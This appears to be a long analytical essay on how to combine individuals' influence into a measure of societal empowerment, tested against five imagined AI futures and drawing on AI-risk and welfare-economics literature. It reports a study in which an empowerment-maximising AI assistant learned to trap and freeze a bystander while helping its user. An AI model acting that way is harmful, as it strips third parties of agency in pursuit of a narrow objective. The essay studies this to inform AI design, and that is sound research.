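# Aggregating individual influence into a measure of societal empowerment

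## The question, and five imagined futures to test the rules on

Societal empowerment is the extent to which the members of a society, taken together, can shape what happens to them and to the world around them. The idea has roots in welfare economics and political philosophy, where Amartya Sen's "capability approach" judges a society by what its people are able to do and be. AI researchers have since taken it up, mostly by asking whether AI will disempower humanity. But influence belongs to individuals, who have very unequal amounts of it. Judging a whole society requires a rule for combining those amounts, and reasonable-looking rules disagree, most of all about whether gains for a few people can offset losses for many.

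Two predictions about AI show why the rule matters. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over civilisation without any AI system ever seizing it. A steady increase in ordinary capability would be enough, whereas most accounts of AI risk describe a fairly sudden loss of control, in which machines outwit people or turn on them together. In this account, machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role, including worker, decision maker, artist and even companion. Firms, governments and audiences switch to them one choice at a time, and institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. By the end, nearly everyone has lost influence, and possibly nobody has gained it.

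*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how a handful of people might use AI to gain control of all the important decisions about the future. Everyone else would lose any meaningful say, though they might live in great material comfort if the powerful allowed it. Large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Whoever directs such a workforce has to persuade it that the project is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce could skip that persuasion.

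*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses one label, "collective disempowerment", for what may come about through either the concentration of power in small groups or its diffusion away from humans entirely. The label makes sense for an ordinary person, who loses influence either way. It fits humanity as a whole less well, because concentrated power is still in human hands. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence over civilisation. 80,000 Hours describes much the same world as the political disempowerment of almost all humans. They agree on the facts, but Bales is asking whether any human has influence over civilisation, while 80,000 Hours is asking how many do.

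A common objection to worries about AI and jobs, which Rob Wiblin raised in an interview for 80,000 Hours, has the same ambiguity. If humans own and operate all the AI systems, the profits flow back to humans, who will be richer and "in a sense more empowered than ever before". Whether that is reassuring depends on which humans receive the profits, and on how much a gain to an owner counts against a loss to someone who owns nothing. Saying "humanity is empowered" is like saying "the class did well in the exam", which could mean a high average, a high pass rate or a respectable lowest mark. A class can easily have one of these without the others.

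Vagueness of this kind does little harm in conversation but more in engineering. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design a goal that would make an AI system look after human power, and they had to write it as a formula. Any such formula contains a rule for weighing one person's power against another's, and the system would act on whatever trade-offs the rule implies, including any its designers had not thought about.

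### Influence, and rules for combining it

Individual influence is how far a person can bring about outcomes they might choose, whether or not they want them now. Heitzig and Potham, who use the term "power", base their measure on all the goals someone could conceivably have, because people's actual goals change and an outsider cannot reliably identify them. Someone with modest wishes can therefore have a great deal of influence. A person may also be content but have almost no influence, if a machine meets their every need on a plan they could not change.

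Philosophers call this kind of power "power-to", meaning the capacity to do a broad range of things. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, Bales roughly defines "power-over" as the ability to get someone else to do what they would not otherwise have done.

One person's gain can offset another's loss only if both are measured in the same unit. Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum" partly because the claim would require a common measure for summing gains and losses. The unit here is the bit. A person with *k* bits can reliably choose among 2 to the power *k* outcomes, so one bit is a yes-or-no choice and four bits are a choice among sixteen outcomes.

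An aggregation rule is a function *W* that turns a list of *n* people's influences, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, into one score. A higher *W*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) means society is better off in terms of empowerment. Some rules only rank lists without scoring them, which is enough to compare one society with another.

Scoring a society only by the list of its members' influence is already a substantial commitment. Heitzig and Potham call it individualism and make it the first of their axioms for combining people's power. Welfare economists make a parallel assumption about well-being, known as welfarism. *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* explains that, under welfarism, two outcomes are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. Applied to influence, this means that a republic and a monarchy with identical lists must get identical scores, even if the republic's citizens govern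 themselves and the monarchy's subjects have their options by royal favour. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake will object to this, however the entries in the list are weighed.

The list also has entries only for humans, so when a decision passes from a person to a machine, the person's entry goes down and no other entry has to go up.

Lazar (2024) points out in *Automatic Authorities* that someone with very little power over any one individual can still have significant power over the group, since small effects on each person can add up to a very large one. Gradual disempowerment could work the same way. A person whose influence falls by a tenth of a bit may hardly notice, but the aggregation rule determines whether eight billion such losses count as catastrophic or negligible.

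### Three conditions on a rule

Much of the argument between rules is about which general conditions a rule ought to meet. Three of them come up again and again.

*Anonymity* means that the score stays the same if two people swap their levels of influence and nothing else changes. This keeps a rule from favouring a particular family, nation or company. It also means the score ignores some distinctions that people care about, such as how someone gained their influence and who had it last year. A judge who holds ten bits by lawful appointment contributes as much to the score as a warlord who holds ten bits by force.

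*Monotonicity* means that more influence for one person, with everyone else's unchanged, is never worse. Heitzig and Potham ask for a stricter version, in which any such gain makes society better. Both versions apply only when nobody else loses influence, so they are less generous to the powerful than they may look. If a tycoon gains influence by closing off other people's options, those people's entries in the list fall, and monotonicity does not settle whether the result is better or worse. It is harder to judge a case in which the tycoon *could* close off those options but hasn't. On a view that Bales discusses and traces to the philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control someone can be a form of domination even if nobody exercises it. A defender of monotonicity can reply that options another person can take away are unreliable, and that the measure of influence should already count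 them for less. This reply seems right, but it requires a lot of the measure. It also doesn't answer someone who thinks that influence is relative, so that when one person becomes much more powerful, everyone else has less influence.

*Separability* means that people unaffected by a choice do not change the ranking of the options. Suppose a town of ten must choose between two schemes that affect only Ana and Ben. One scheme leaves them with 3 bits each, and the other leaves Ana with 1 bit and Ben with 6. A separable rule ranks the two schemes the same way no matter how many bits the other eight residents have.

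There is a strong practical case for separability. Without it, an official making a local decision, or an AI system working in one town, might first have to find out how much influence everyone else on Earth has.

People who care about the overall pattern of influence object to separability. If the other eight have 1 bit each, the uneven scheme puts Ben far above everyone else in town. If they have 6 bits each, the same scheme makes Ben their equal and leaves Ana alone at the bottom. Someone who objects to one person having far more influence than everyone else has a reason to oppose the scheme in the first town that doesn't apply in the second, but a separable rule must rank the schemes the same way in both.

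### The five futures

The table gives five imagined societies of ten people each. The figures are invented to show how the rules differ, since several rules might give the same result by accident with more realistic figures.

| Future | Influence of persons 1 to 9 (bits each) | Influence of person 10 (bits) | What the future represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | Like the present: most people have moderate influence and one has much more |
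| B | 1 | 40 | Concentrated: one person commands the AI systems |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | Equal: everyone has the same, slightly more than most people have in A |
| D | 2 | 2 | AI-managed: machines run most things and each person keeps a few choices |
| E | 8 | 1.5 | One left out: AI greatly empowers nine people and passes over the tenth |

Future A only roughly resembles the present, because actual inequality has far more levels. 80,000 Hours reports that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men have a combined fortune of around $1 trillion.

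B and D are simple versions of the two predictions about AI. In B, nine people have one yes-or-no choice each, while the tenth can choose among roughly a trillion outcomes. One ruler among ten people is a much larger share of the population than a handful among billions, which raises B's score under any rule that adds up influence. In D, nobody rules, and everyone has less influence than in A. The row doesn't show the lost influence because it went to machines. Those machines may treat people very well, which would matter a great deal to the people there, but the table leaves this out because kind treatment is not influence.

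E illustrates what anonymity implies. Suppose A turns into E. The person left with 1.5 bits might be the one who had 10 in A, and some readers will feel that person has little to complain about. Or it might be one of the nine who had 4, who has now lost more than half of a modest share while the other eight doubled theirs. Both histories end in the same list, so an anonymous rule must give them the same score.

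All five rows are snapshots, with no time or chance involved. Heitzig and Potham also combine power across moments and across uncertain outcomes. Leaving out time and chance probably makes B look better than it should, since 80,000 Hours expects concentrated power to become entrenched, and the nine could not count on keeping even their one bit. But it keeps the arithmetic short enough to do by hand. Every future has ten people, so population size doesn't affect any comparison.

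The five futures form ten pairs, and monotonicity alone settles two of them. Everyone has more influence in A and in C than in D, so no rule that meets the condition can rank D above either. Anonymity and separability settle none of the other eight, which include the comparison between B, where a single person has enormous influence, and D, where nobody has much.

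## Measuring one person's influence, and why the unit matters

The five futures assign each person a number of bits without explaining how to calculate it for a real person. Researchers have proposed two measures that could be used for this. They agree in simple cases but can differ widely on who has influence. Neither measure establishes whether bits are the right unit to add up across people. Depending on the unit, the highest total belongs either to future B, which has a single ruler, or to future E, where nine of the ten people do well.

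### Channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), sought one quantity that could score any creature's situation. Sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they argued that each brings more options. Counting the available actions would measure this crudely, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. So they treated the world as a communication channel, with actions as the signal sent and later observations as the signal received.

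The calculation starts from *p*(*s*|*a*), the probability of each later observation *s* after each sequence of actions *a*. Suppose the agent picks its actions at random, with probabilities *p*(*a*). Someone who saw only *s* would then learn something about *a*, and the average amount, in bits, is the mutual information:

Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)]

The sum runs over all actions and observations, and *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of *s*. The largest value of this sum over all possible *p*(*a*) is the capacity of the channel, which Klyubin and colleagues call the agent's empowerment.

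A lift with four buttons that reliably lead to four different floors has a capacity of 2 bits, because the floor reveals which button the passenger pressed. If two buttons lead to the same floor, the capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the lift goes to a random floor whichever button the passenger presses, the capacity is zero.

The random button-pressing is only a way to measure influence. A real passenger presses the button for the floor they want. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the action probabilities that achieve the capacity differ from those that govern how an agent actually behaves.

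A person's measured influence also depends on which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The outcome is the same if only the visible page matters, but different if the feeling in the hands matters too. They count outcomes as different only if the agent can perceive the difference. Oddly, this rule implies that a factory owner who poisons a river and never finds out has no influence over the river. Later researchers often use states of the world instead of observations, which would include the owner's effect on the river, but somebody still has to decide how finely to describe those states.

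A bigger problem is that nothing in the formula refers to what anyone might want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case with four possible goals, three time steps and a robot that must choose between two policies:

- The robot can unlock a board of seven switches and block all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight possibilities, so the capacity over three steps is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits.
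- The robot can freeze the board and let the person reach any of the goals. There are then 13 possible histories (four goals, each reached at one of three steps, or no goal at all), and the capacity is log₂ 13, about 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximised the person's channel capacity would choose the switchboard. The person would have 9 bits of influence but could not achieve any of the four goals. With more switches or more time, the gap between the two policies grows without limit.

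### Attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by starting from goals. For each goal a person might conceivably have, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. A goal that already holds scores 1. Any other goal scores a discount factor, slightly below 1, times its average score one step later. With a factor of 0.9, a goal that someone is sure to reach in two steps scores 0.81. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the scores of all the possible goals, then

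individual power = log₂ (*c*₁^ζ + *c*₂^ζ + …)

where ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Leaving the discount aside, a person who can choose among *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits.

Setting the exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable outcomes. Suppose one guest can order soup or salad, while another can order only "a starter" or "a dessert", and the kitchen chooses between soup and salad, or cake and fruit, by coin toss. The first guest has two goals that each score 1, and the second has four that each score ½. If ζ were 1, both sums would be 2 and both guests would have one bit. With ζ = 2, the second guest's sum falls to 4 × ¼ = 1, which is zero bits. In general, the first guest has one bit and the second has 2 − ζ bits, so the first has more whenever ζ is above 1. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of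 the theory, describes this as a kind of risk aversion. Channel capacity is one bit for both guests, because each guest's order can be inferred from the dish served.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because of symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits. If chance picks one of the *k* outcomes whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, which is −log₂ *k* when ζ = 2. They interpret this as nature having all the power that the person had in the first case. This choice implies that a prisoner on a fixed timetable has zero bits, while one whose day depends on a lottery has fewer than zero. That may be right, since nobody can plan around a lottery, but symmetry alone is a weak reason to believe it.

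Individual power also allows for bounded rationality, meaning that people make mistakes and act on habit or false beliefs. The scores come from a model of how the person would actually behave in pursuit of each goal. For example, a person might have one button per goal and be nine times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one. With *k* buttons, they succeed with probability 9/(*k* + 8). If ζ = 2, their power is 0.70 bits with two buttons, 1.34 bits with eight, and zero with 64, when they succeed only one time in eight. Their channel capacity in the same three cases rises from 1 bit to 3 to 6, because it doesn't account for the mistakes they would make.

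The best menu size for this person is eight. Heitzig and Potham's general formula for the best size is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how rational the person is and e^β is the "nine times" in the example.

Rearranging a user's controls makes the measures diverge in the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an observation by Reddy, Levine and Dragan that randomly rearranging an interface's keys doesn't change how much information flows from the user's commands to the next state. But a user who doesn't know the new layout will achieve very little.

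This realism requires somebody to supply a model of behaviour and a list of goals. Two people with identical menus get different scores if the model treats one of them as more error-prone, and a model built on patronising assumptions could imply that elderly people have little influence to lose. The list of goals also affects the score. The switchboard would score much higher if the list included patterns on the board, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that a different list gives different numbers. Heitzig and Potham worry that a list may include many fine variations on some goals and few on others. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, but then the score depends on how detailed the description of the world is.

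The two kinds of bit are also not interchangeable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed both measures (with ζ = 1) for 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Channel capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and individual power averaged 1.228 bits. The rank correlation they report implies that the measures disagree about the order of about one pair of situations in five, even though none of these situations contained useless switches or rewired controls. In the five futures, everyone's choices are assumed to be reliable, so both measures give the same number if each outcome is also a possible goal.

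### Adding bits and adding options

Both measures involve a logarithm. For one person with reliable options this is harmless, because more bits always means more options. It matters a great deal when someone adds several people's numbers, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them. For example, two people with 4 bits each have 16 options each. Adding their bits gives 8, which corresponds to 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of choices, while adding their options gives 32.

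| Future | Total bits | Total options |
|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 1,168 |
| B | 49 | about 1.1 trillion |
| C | 45 | about 226 |
| D | 20 | 40 |
| E | 73.5 | about 2,307 |

E has the highest total in bits, but B has the highest in options, by a factor of nearly 500 million. The nine ordinary people in B contribute 18 options to its total, and if each lost their one remaining choice, the total would fall by nine.

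The people and their choices are the same in both columns, so the answers differ only because of the unit. Suppose a person with 4 bits loses one and a person with 10 bits gains one. Total bits stay the same. But the first person goes from 16 options to 8 and the second from 1,024 to 2,048, so total options rise by 1,016, and the one gain would offset 128 such losses.

Now suppose the person with 1,024 options gives up 8 of them and the person with 16 gains 8. Total options stay the same, but total bits rise by about 0.57, because the person with 16 gains more than half a bit and the person with 1,024 loses only about a hundredth of a bit. Adding bits therefore favours an equal spread of options, while adding options favours an unequal spread of bits, so choosing which unit to add up means taking a position on inequality.

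In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", because their rule for combining people transforms the numbers again. The later version derives the logarithm from the condition that a person's power in two unconnected games together should be the sum of their power in each. For example, four options in one game and eight in the other give 32 combinations, and 2 bits plus 3 bits is 5 bits. This is a good reason to use bits within one person's life, but it doesn't establish whether a bit for Ana is worth as much as a bit for Ben.

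Options can also be valued by how much they help a person get what they want. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study a person's "menu", the set of outcomes they can obtain by changing the preferences they report. (In a yes-or-no vote, the average menu size is one plus the chance of casting the deciding vote.) They show that if every ordering of a person's preferences is equally likely, the chance of getting the favourite outcome is proportional to the average menu size. The thousandth option therefore raises that chance as much as the second, which supports adding up options.

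But people can usually manage without their favourite option. Suppose a person ranks 999 jobs and can choose from a random selection of them. With one job on offer they get, on average, their 500th choice. With four they get their 200th, with 99 their 10th, and with 199 their 5th. The first three extra offers move them up 300 places, while the last hundred move them up only five. If something near the top of the list is good enough, the value of extra options falls quickly, and bits are the better of the two units.

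### What each rule needs to compare

Different aggregation rules require different comparisons between people. In the earlier example, one scheme gives Ana and Ben 3 bits each, and the other gives Ana 1 bit and Ben 6. The uneven scheme has the higher total, 7 bits to 6. The even scheme ranks higher under maximin, which compares schemes by their least influential person, because that person has 3 bits rather than 1.

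Now suppose whoever measured Ana's influence overlooked three yes-or-no choices that she has under both schemes. After the correction, the even scheme gives Ana 6 bits and Ben 3, and the uneven one gives Ana 4 and Ben 6. The uneven scheme still has the higher total by one bit, but maximin now favours it too, by 4 to 3. Ranking the schemes by total requires only comparable differences, to tell whether Ana's loss is bigger than Ben's gain, while ranking them by maximin requires comparable levels, to tell whether Ana has less than Ben.

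Converting everyone from bits to options, by contrast, can reverse a ranking by totals, as it does for B and E, but it cannot affect maximin, because the person with the fewest bits also has the fewest options. Rules that give extra weight to people with little influence require comparing both gains and levels between people, since they weight each gain by the recipient's level of influence.

Economists worked this out for well-being. Sen set out the kinds of comparability in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). D'Aspremont and Gevers, in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), linked adding up well-being to comparing gains and losses across people. They linked leximin, which ranks outcomes by the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off, to comparing levels across people. Roberts, in *Possibility Theorems with Interpersonally Comparable Welfare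 Levels* (1980), studied which rules remain possible when only levels can be compared.

Utility alone allows neither comparison, because a utility function represents a person's preferences equally well if someone doubles every number or adds 100 to each. Influence looks more promising because, with reliable options, zero bits means the person cannot change the outcome, and the same procedure applies to everyone. Heitzig and Potham say that scoring each goal between 0 and 1 avoids domination by "utility monsters", imaginary beings with unlimited utility. This is true for any single goal, but there is no limit on how many goals a person can attain, and the ruler in B dominates the total of options just as a utility monster would dominate a total of utility.

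The comparison also fails if the measurer describes Ben's affairs in more detail than Ana's, because Ben will then appear to have more options. Bits are less vulnerable to this error than option counts. If the extra detail adds one yes-or-no choice to Ben's score in every future, each future's total rises by one bit and the ranking of futures stays the same. Counting options instead doubles Ben's contribution in every future, which may change the ranking.

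### Whether one option is as good as another

Comparing people by their options assumes that the options have equal worth. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed how easily one can become committed to that assumption. They began with three conditions on what it means for one set of options to offer more freedom than another:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- Two options offer more freedom than one.
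- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more.

Together, these conditions imply that freedom depends only on the number of options. The first condition makes tea alone equal to coffee alone, so the third makes tea with juice equal to coffee with juice. Repeating this step makes any two sets of the same size equal, and the second condition ranks larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result a "naive principle".

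Basteck and Lojkine discuss an objection to measuring freedom by counting the outcomes available to a person. If someone can already travel in a blue car, an otherwise identical red car adds little freedom, but it raises the count as much as a train would. Basteck and Lojkine respond by counting two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have. This solves the problem only if none of those possible preferences depends on a car's colour.

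Sen's more fundamental objection, in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991), is that three options a person finds dreadful offer less freedom than three they find excellent, so a judgment about freedom has to take account of what people value. The opposite extreme is to judge a set only by its best option. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, note that a worse second option then adds nothing, even though the person might come to prefer it or the best option might become unavailable. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, proposes a method that can reproduce either extreme, depending on which preferences one considers. Heitzig and Potham's list of goals plays a similar role.

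Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), defends measuring freedom without weighing options by their worth. He argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do, and that a measure weighted by worth leaves this out. The argument is persuasive when a person's future wants are unknown, but less so when whoever supplies the options also decides which ones to supply. In future D, where machines run most things, each person can choose among four outcomes, and the count is the same whether those are careers or lunches.

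Sen's objection seems right for comparing societies, but accepting it brings back a problem with utility that counting options was supposed to avoid. If each option counts for what it is worth to the person who has it, then comparing Ana with Ben again means comparing how much things matter to each of them. A public list of important choices, with the same weights for everyone, would avoid this problem, though Heitzig and Potham note that such lists are difficult to compile. Without such a list, people are easier to compare by counting options than by utility, but only if a choice of lunch counts as much as a choice of career.

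## Total and average influence

The total rule scores a society by adding up everyone's influence:

*W* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

The average rule divides the same sum by the number of people:

*W* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

Total and average influence rank societies of the same size in the same order, because the average is the total divided by the number of people. All five futures have ten people, so both rules rank them the same way.

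| Future | Total (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 73.5 | 7.35 |
| B | 49 | 4.9 |
| A | 46 | 4.6 |
| C | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 20 | 2 |

Most people would question ranking B above A. Nine people have 4 bits each in A and 1 bit each in B, a combined loss of 27, while the tenth has 10 bits in A and 40 in B, a gain of 30. The total rises by 3 bits, although nine of the ten people are left with only a single yes-or-no choice.

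### The case for adding up

Adding is attractive mainly because a bit counts the same whoever holds it, so nobody has to decide whether a president's influence matters more than a prisoner's, or by how much. Ranking A above B requires counting some of the ruler's bits for less than other people's, and a defender of the total rule can fairly ask for a justification.

The economist John Harsanyi argued for averaging well-being on the grounds that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would want the average to be as high as possible. Applied to influence, this argument favours B, where such a person can expect 4.9 bits, over A, where they can expect 4.6. But in B they would have a 90% chance of getting 1 bit, so a cautious person might well prefer A. Harsanyi didn't need to account for caution separately because he measured well-being by the gambles people would accept, which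 already reflect their attitude to risk. Bits don't reflect that attitude, so the argument is much weaker for influence.

The total rule also counts every gain in influence that leaves nobody else with less. If the nine fortunate people in E each gained another bit and the tenth lost nothing, the total would rise by 9 bits. Maximin would not change, because the least influential person would still have 1.5 bits. This difference matters because many real improvements reach only some people.

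Totals and averages are also relatively easy to estimate. If influence varies across a population with a standard deviation of 3 bits, a random sample of 900 people gives the average to within about 0.2 bits, 19 times out of 20. Errors that overstate one person's influence and understate another's tend to cancel. But finding the least influential person could require examining everyone.

Sampling works badly when a few people hold much of the influence. In a society of a million where one person has a million bits and everyone else has one, the true average is about 2. If we sampled 900 people, the chance of including the most influential person would be less than one in a thousand, and without that person we would estimate the average as 1. So the total is easiest to estimate when influence is spread fairly evenly, which is also when the choice of aggregation rule matters least.

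### One person's gain against everyone else's losses

The ruler in B resembles the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick invented in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism. In classical utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness. The monster gains more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up, so total happiness is highest when the monster gets everything.

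Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. Nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, and Parfit thought that a case nobody can imagine can't test a moral principle. This reply doesn't carry over to influence. We can easily imagine one person deciding what happens to millions of others, because dictators have done it.

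An influence monster doesn't need unusual abilities, either. Suppose the tenth person in A takes over three of the four yes-or-no choices that each of the others has, deciding where they live, what work they do and whom they marry. The nine lose 27 bits and the tenth gains 27, so the total is still 46. The total rule therefore gives this society the same score as one in which the nine run their own lives. If the takeover brings the tenth person any further influence, such as the 3 extra bits in B, the score goes up.

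One reply is that a person's influence has a limit. A ruler who took three choices from each of eight billion people would have 24 billion decisions to make, which would take about 760 years at one per second without sleep. A measure that counted only the choices a person could actually make would assign the ruler far fewer than 24 billion bits, and the total would fall. Channel capacity has no such limit, but Heitzig and Potham's measure has one of roughly this kind because it allows for human error.

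This is a good reply when there is one ruler and a very large population. It doesn't help the nine people in B, since anyone can make 40 yes-or-no decisions. It also becomes weaker as the number of rulers grows. If the limit were a billion bits per person, the gains of 25 rulers could outweigh the losses of everyone else on Earth.

Another reply appeals to diminishing returns. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) makes the point about wealth: small improvements for a hundred other people outweigh a trillionaire's losses. Whether the same is true of influence depends on how resources turn into influence. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that divides a fixed stock of resources between two people, and a similar case shows how much depends on this. With 12 units of money to divide, the total rule gives three different answers:

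| Influence from *m* units of money | Total from an even split | Total if one person gets everything |
|---|---|---|
| log₂(1 + *m*) bits | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| *m*/3 bits | 4 | 4 |
| *m*²/12 bits | 6 | 12 |

In the first row, each extra unit of money brings less influence than the one before, so the total rule favours equality. In the second, total influence is the same no matter who gets the money. Heitzig and Potham think this case is plausible if people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. The third row has increasing returns, which can occur wherever the largest holder gets control. For example, a shareholder with 51% of the votes can overrule everyone else. A leader who can buy AI labour instead of having to persuade a human workforce is probably closer to the second or third row than to the first.

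So the total rule protects people with little influence only where returns diminish. An extra bit may also matter less to someone who already has many, but accounting for that means replacing the total rule with one that weights people's gains differently.

### An assistant, a user and a bystander

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies on a very small scale how helping one person can leave another worse off. Its test suite, Disempower-Grid, is a set of simulated worlds made of squares, with walls and movable boxes. Each world contains an AI assistant, a user it is supposed to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander are simple programs that walk to a goal square, in some versions after touching a key. They do not compete, because each earns its own reward and both can stand on the same goal square.

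The assistant doesn't know what either of them wants. It learns by trial and error to maximise the user's options, which Yang and colleagues measured in four ways: a simplified relative of channel capacity, the number of squares the user can reach, and two measures of how spread out the user's final positions are. They also varied what the assistant could do. In some worlds it moved around the grid and pushed boxes, with or without the ability to pull them back. In others it had no body and could move any box, and in one version it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

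In one layout, the assistant learned to push a box that was in the user's way, which shut the bystander in a corridor. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside, but the objective did not reward the harmless option more. Where the assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so more and more often as training went on.

Yang and colleagues then generated many layouts automatically and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and the measure of options. The layout generator placed the user where boxes could trap them, so these percentages don't reliably indicate how often an assistant would do this in a home or a hospital. But the results show that the effect doesn't depend on one carefully chosen map or on a conflict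 between what the two people want.

In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They took the idea from van der Heiden and colleagues, whose *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) used it to help artificial agents work together. The test covered 110 layouts that differed only in where the key and the goals were. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. The assistant that maximised the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than with the user-only assistant, but the user earned significantly less.

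The first assistant in effect maximised a sum that gave the bystander's influence a weight of zero. Giving the bystander the same weight as the user was enough to prevent the harm, which is a reason to count everyone. Yang and colleagues didn't test any other rules that count everyone, so their result isn't a reason to prefer the total rule to those.

The test also could not have produced a ruler like the one in B, because the user and the bystander had the same few moves, and on this measure a person's empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of moves available. The utility-monster objection applies only when one person can gain enormously at another's expense, and neither of them could.

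The user's lower reward matters to anyone who wants their own assistant. Van der Heiden and colleagues had added empowerment to an ordinary reward for completing a task, while this assistant pursued only empowerment, which may explain part of the loss. When used to judge a society, though, the total rule gives the assistant's user no priority over anyone else. Yang and colleagues accept that an assistant that gives up some of the user's reward to preserve a bystander's agency may be better aligned with society's values. But they doubt that an objective that lowers the user's reward in this way makes for effective assistance, and they warn that it may not work with many bystanders, since the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

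### When the number of people changes

Total and average can rank two societies differently only when the societies differ in size. D has the lowest score of the five futures, but the machines that run most things there might be able to support more people. With 25 people at 2 bits each, D would have a total of 50 bits, more than B. With 37 people it would have 74, more than E, where nine of the ten people have four times as much influence as anyone in D. D's average would remain 2 bits however many people lived there.

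Parfit showed that if only total well-being counts, then for any ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and described such lives as having nothing but "muzak and potatoes". A similar comparison for influence might be between ten billion people who have 8 bits each and a trillion people who have a tenth of a bit each. The first society has a total of 80 billion bits and the second has 100 billion. A tenth of a bit is the channel capacity of a yes-or-no switch that produces the chosen result about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

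Parfit described the vast population as another utility monster, but one that people can imagine, since it requires only a great many drab lives. Crooked Timber objects that Parfit's intuitions come from situations that could never arise in a real polity. Parfit had already answered that if a principle ranks a terrible outcome as the best, the technical impossibility of that outcome does not make the principle more plausible. A managed society that supports a few times as many people, as in the larger versions of D, is also not far-fetched.

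The conclusion seems harder to accept for influence than for happiness. Many people think that an extra happy life is good in itself, so that enough such lives could make up for a lower quality of life. It is much less natural to think that adding people who can hardly affect anything makes humanity more empowered.

The average rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it can count additions that look harmless or even good as making a society worse. If an eleventh person with 4 bits joined B without reducing anyone else's influence, they would have four times as much influence as most people there, but the average would fall from 4.9 to 4.82. If the same person joined D, the average would rise from 2 to 2.18. Under this rule, whether the newcomer improves a society depends on how much influence everyone else has, including people the newcomer never meets.

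Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox explains why it is difficult to avoid both problems. Applied to influence, it begins with ten people who have 8 bits each. Ten more people are then added, with 4 bits each, on a continent the first ten have never heard of. Nobody has lost anything, so it is hard to believe that this is worse. If everyone then has 6.5 bits instead, the second group gains more than the first group loses, and had less to begin with, so this looks like an improvement. It follows that a population of twenty with 6.5 bits each is no worse than a population of ten with 8 bits each. Repeating the argument leads to the conclusion that a vast population in which each person has almost no influence is no worse either.

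The total rises at each step, from 80 to 120 to 130 bits. The average falls from 8 to 6, then rises to 6.5, so the average rule blocks the argument at the first step because it counts adding the people on the other continent as a loss. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point out that formal proofs show any theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion has to give up some other plausible condition.

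One compromise is to subtract a fixed "critical level" from each person's influence before adding. With a critical level of 3 bits, each person in D contributes −1, so a larger D scores worse. But any newcomer with less than 3 bits counts as a loss, even in a society where nobody else has more than 1. Heitzig and Potham, whose own rule scores every added person as a loss, leave these questions open. They expect problems of population ethics and the question of who counts as human to arise for AI systems that operate on a very large scale.

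### Counting the dead

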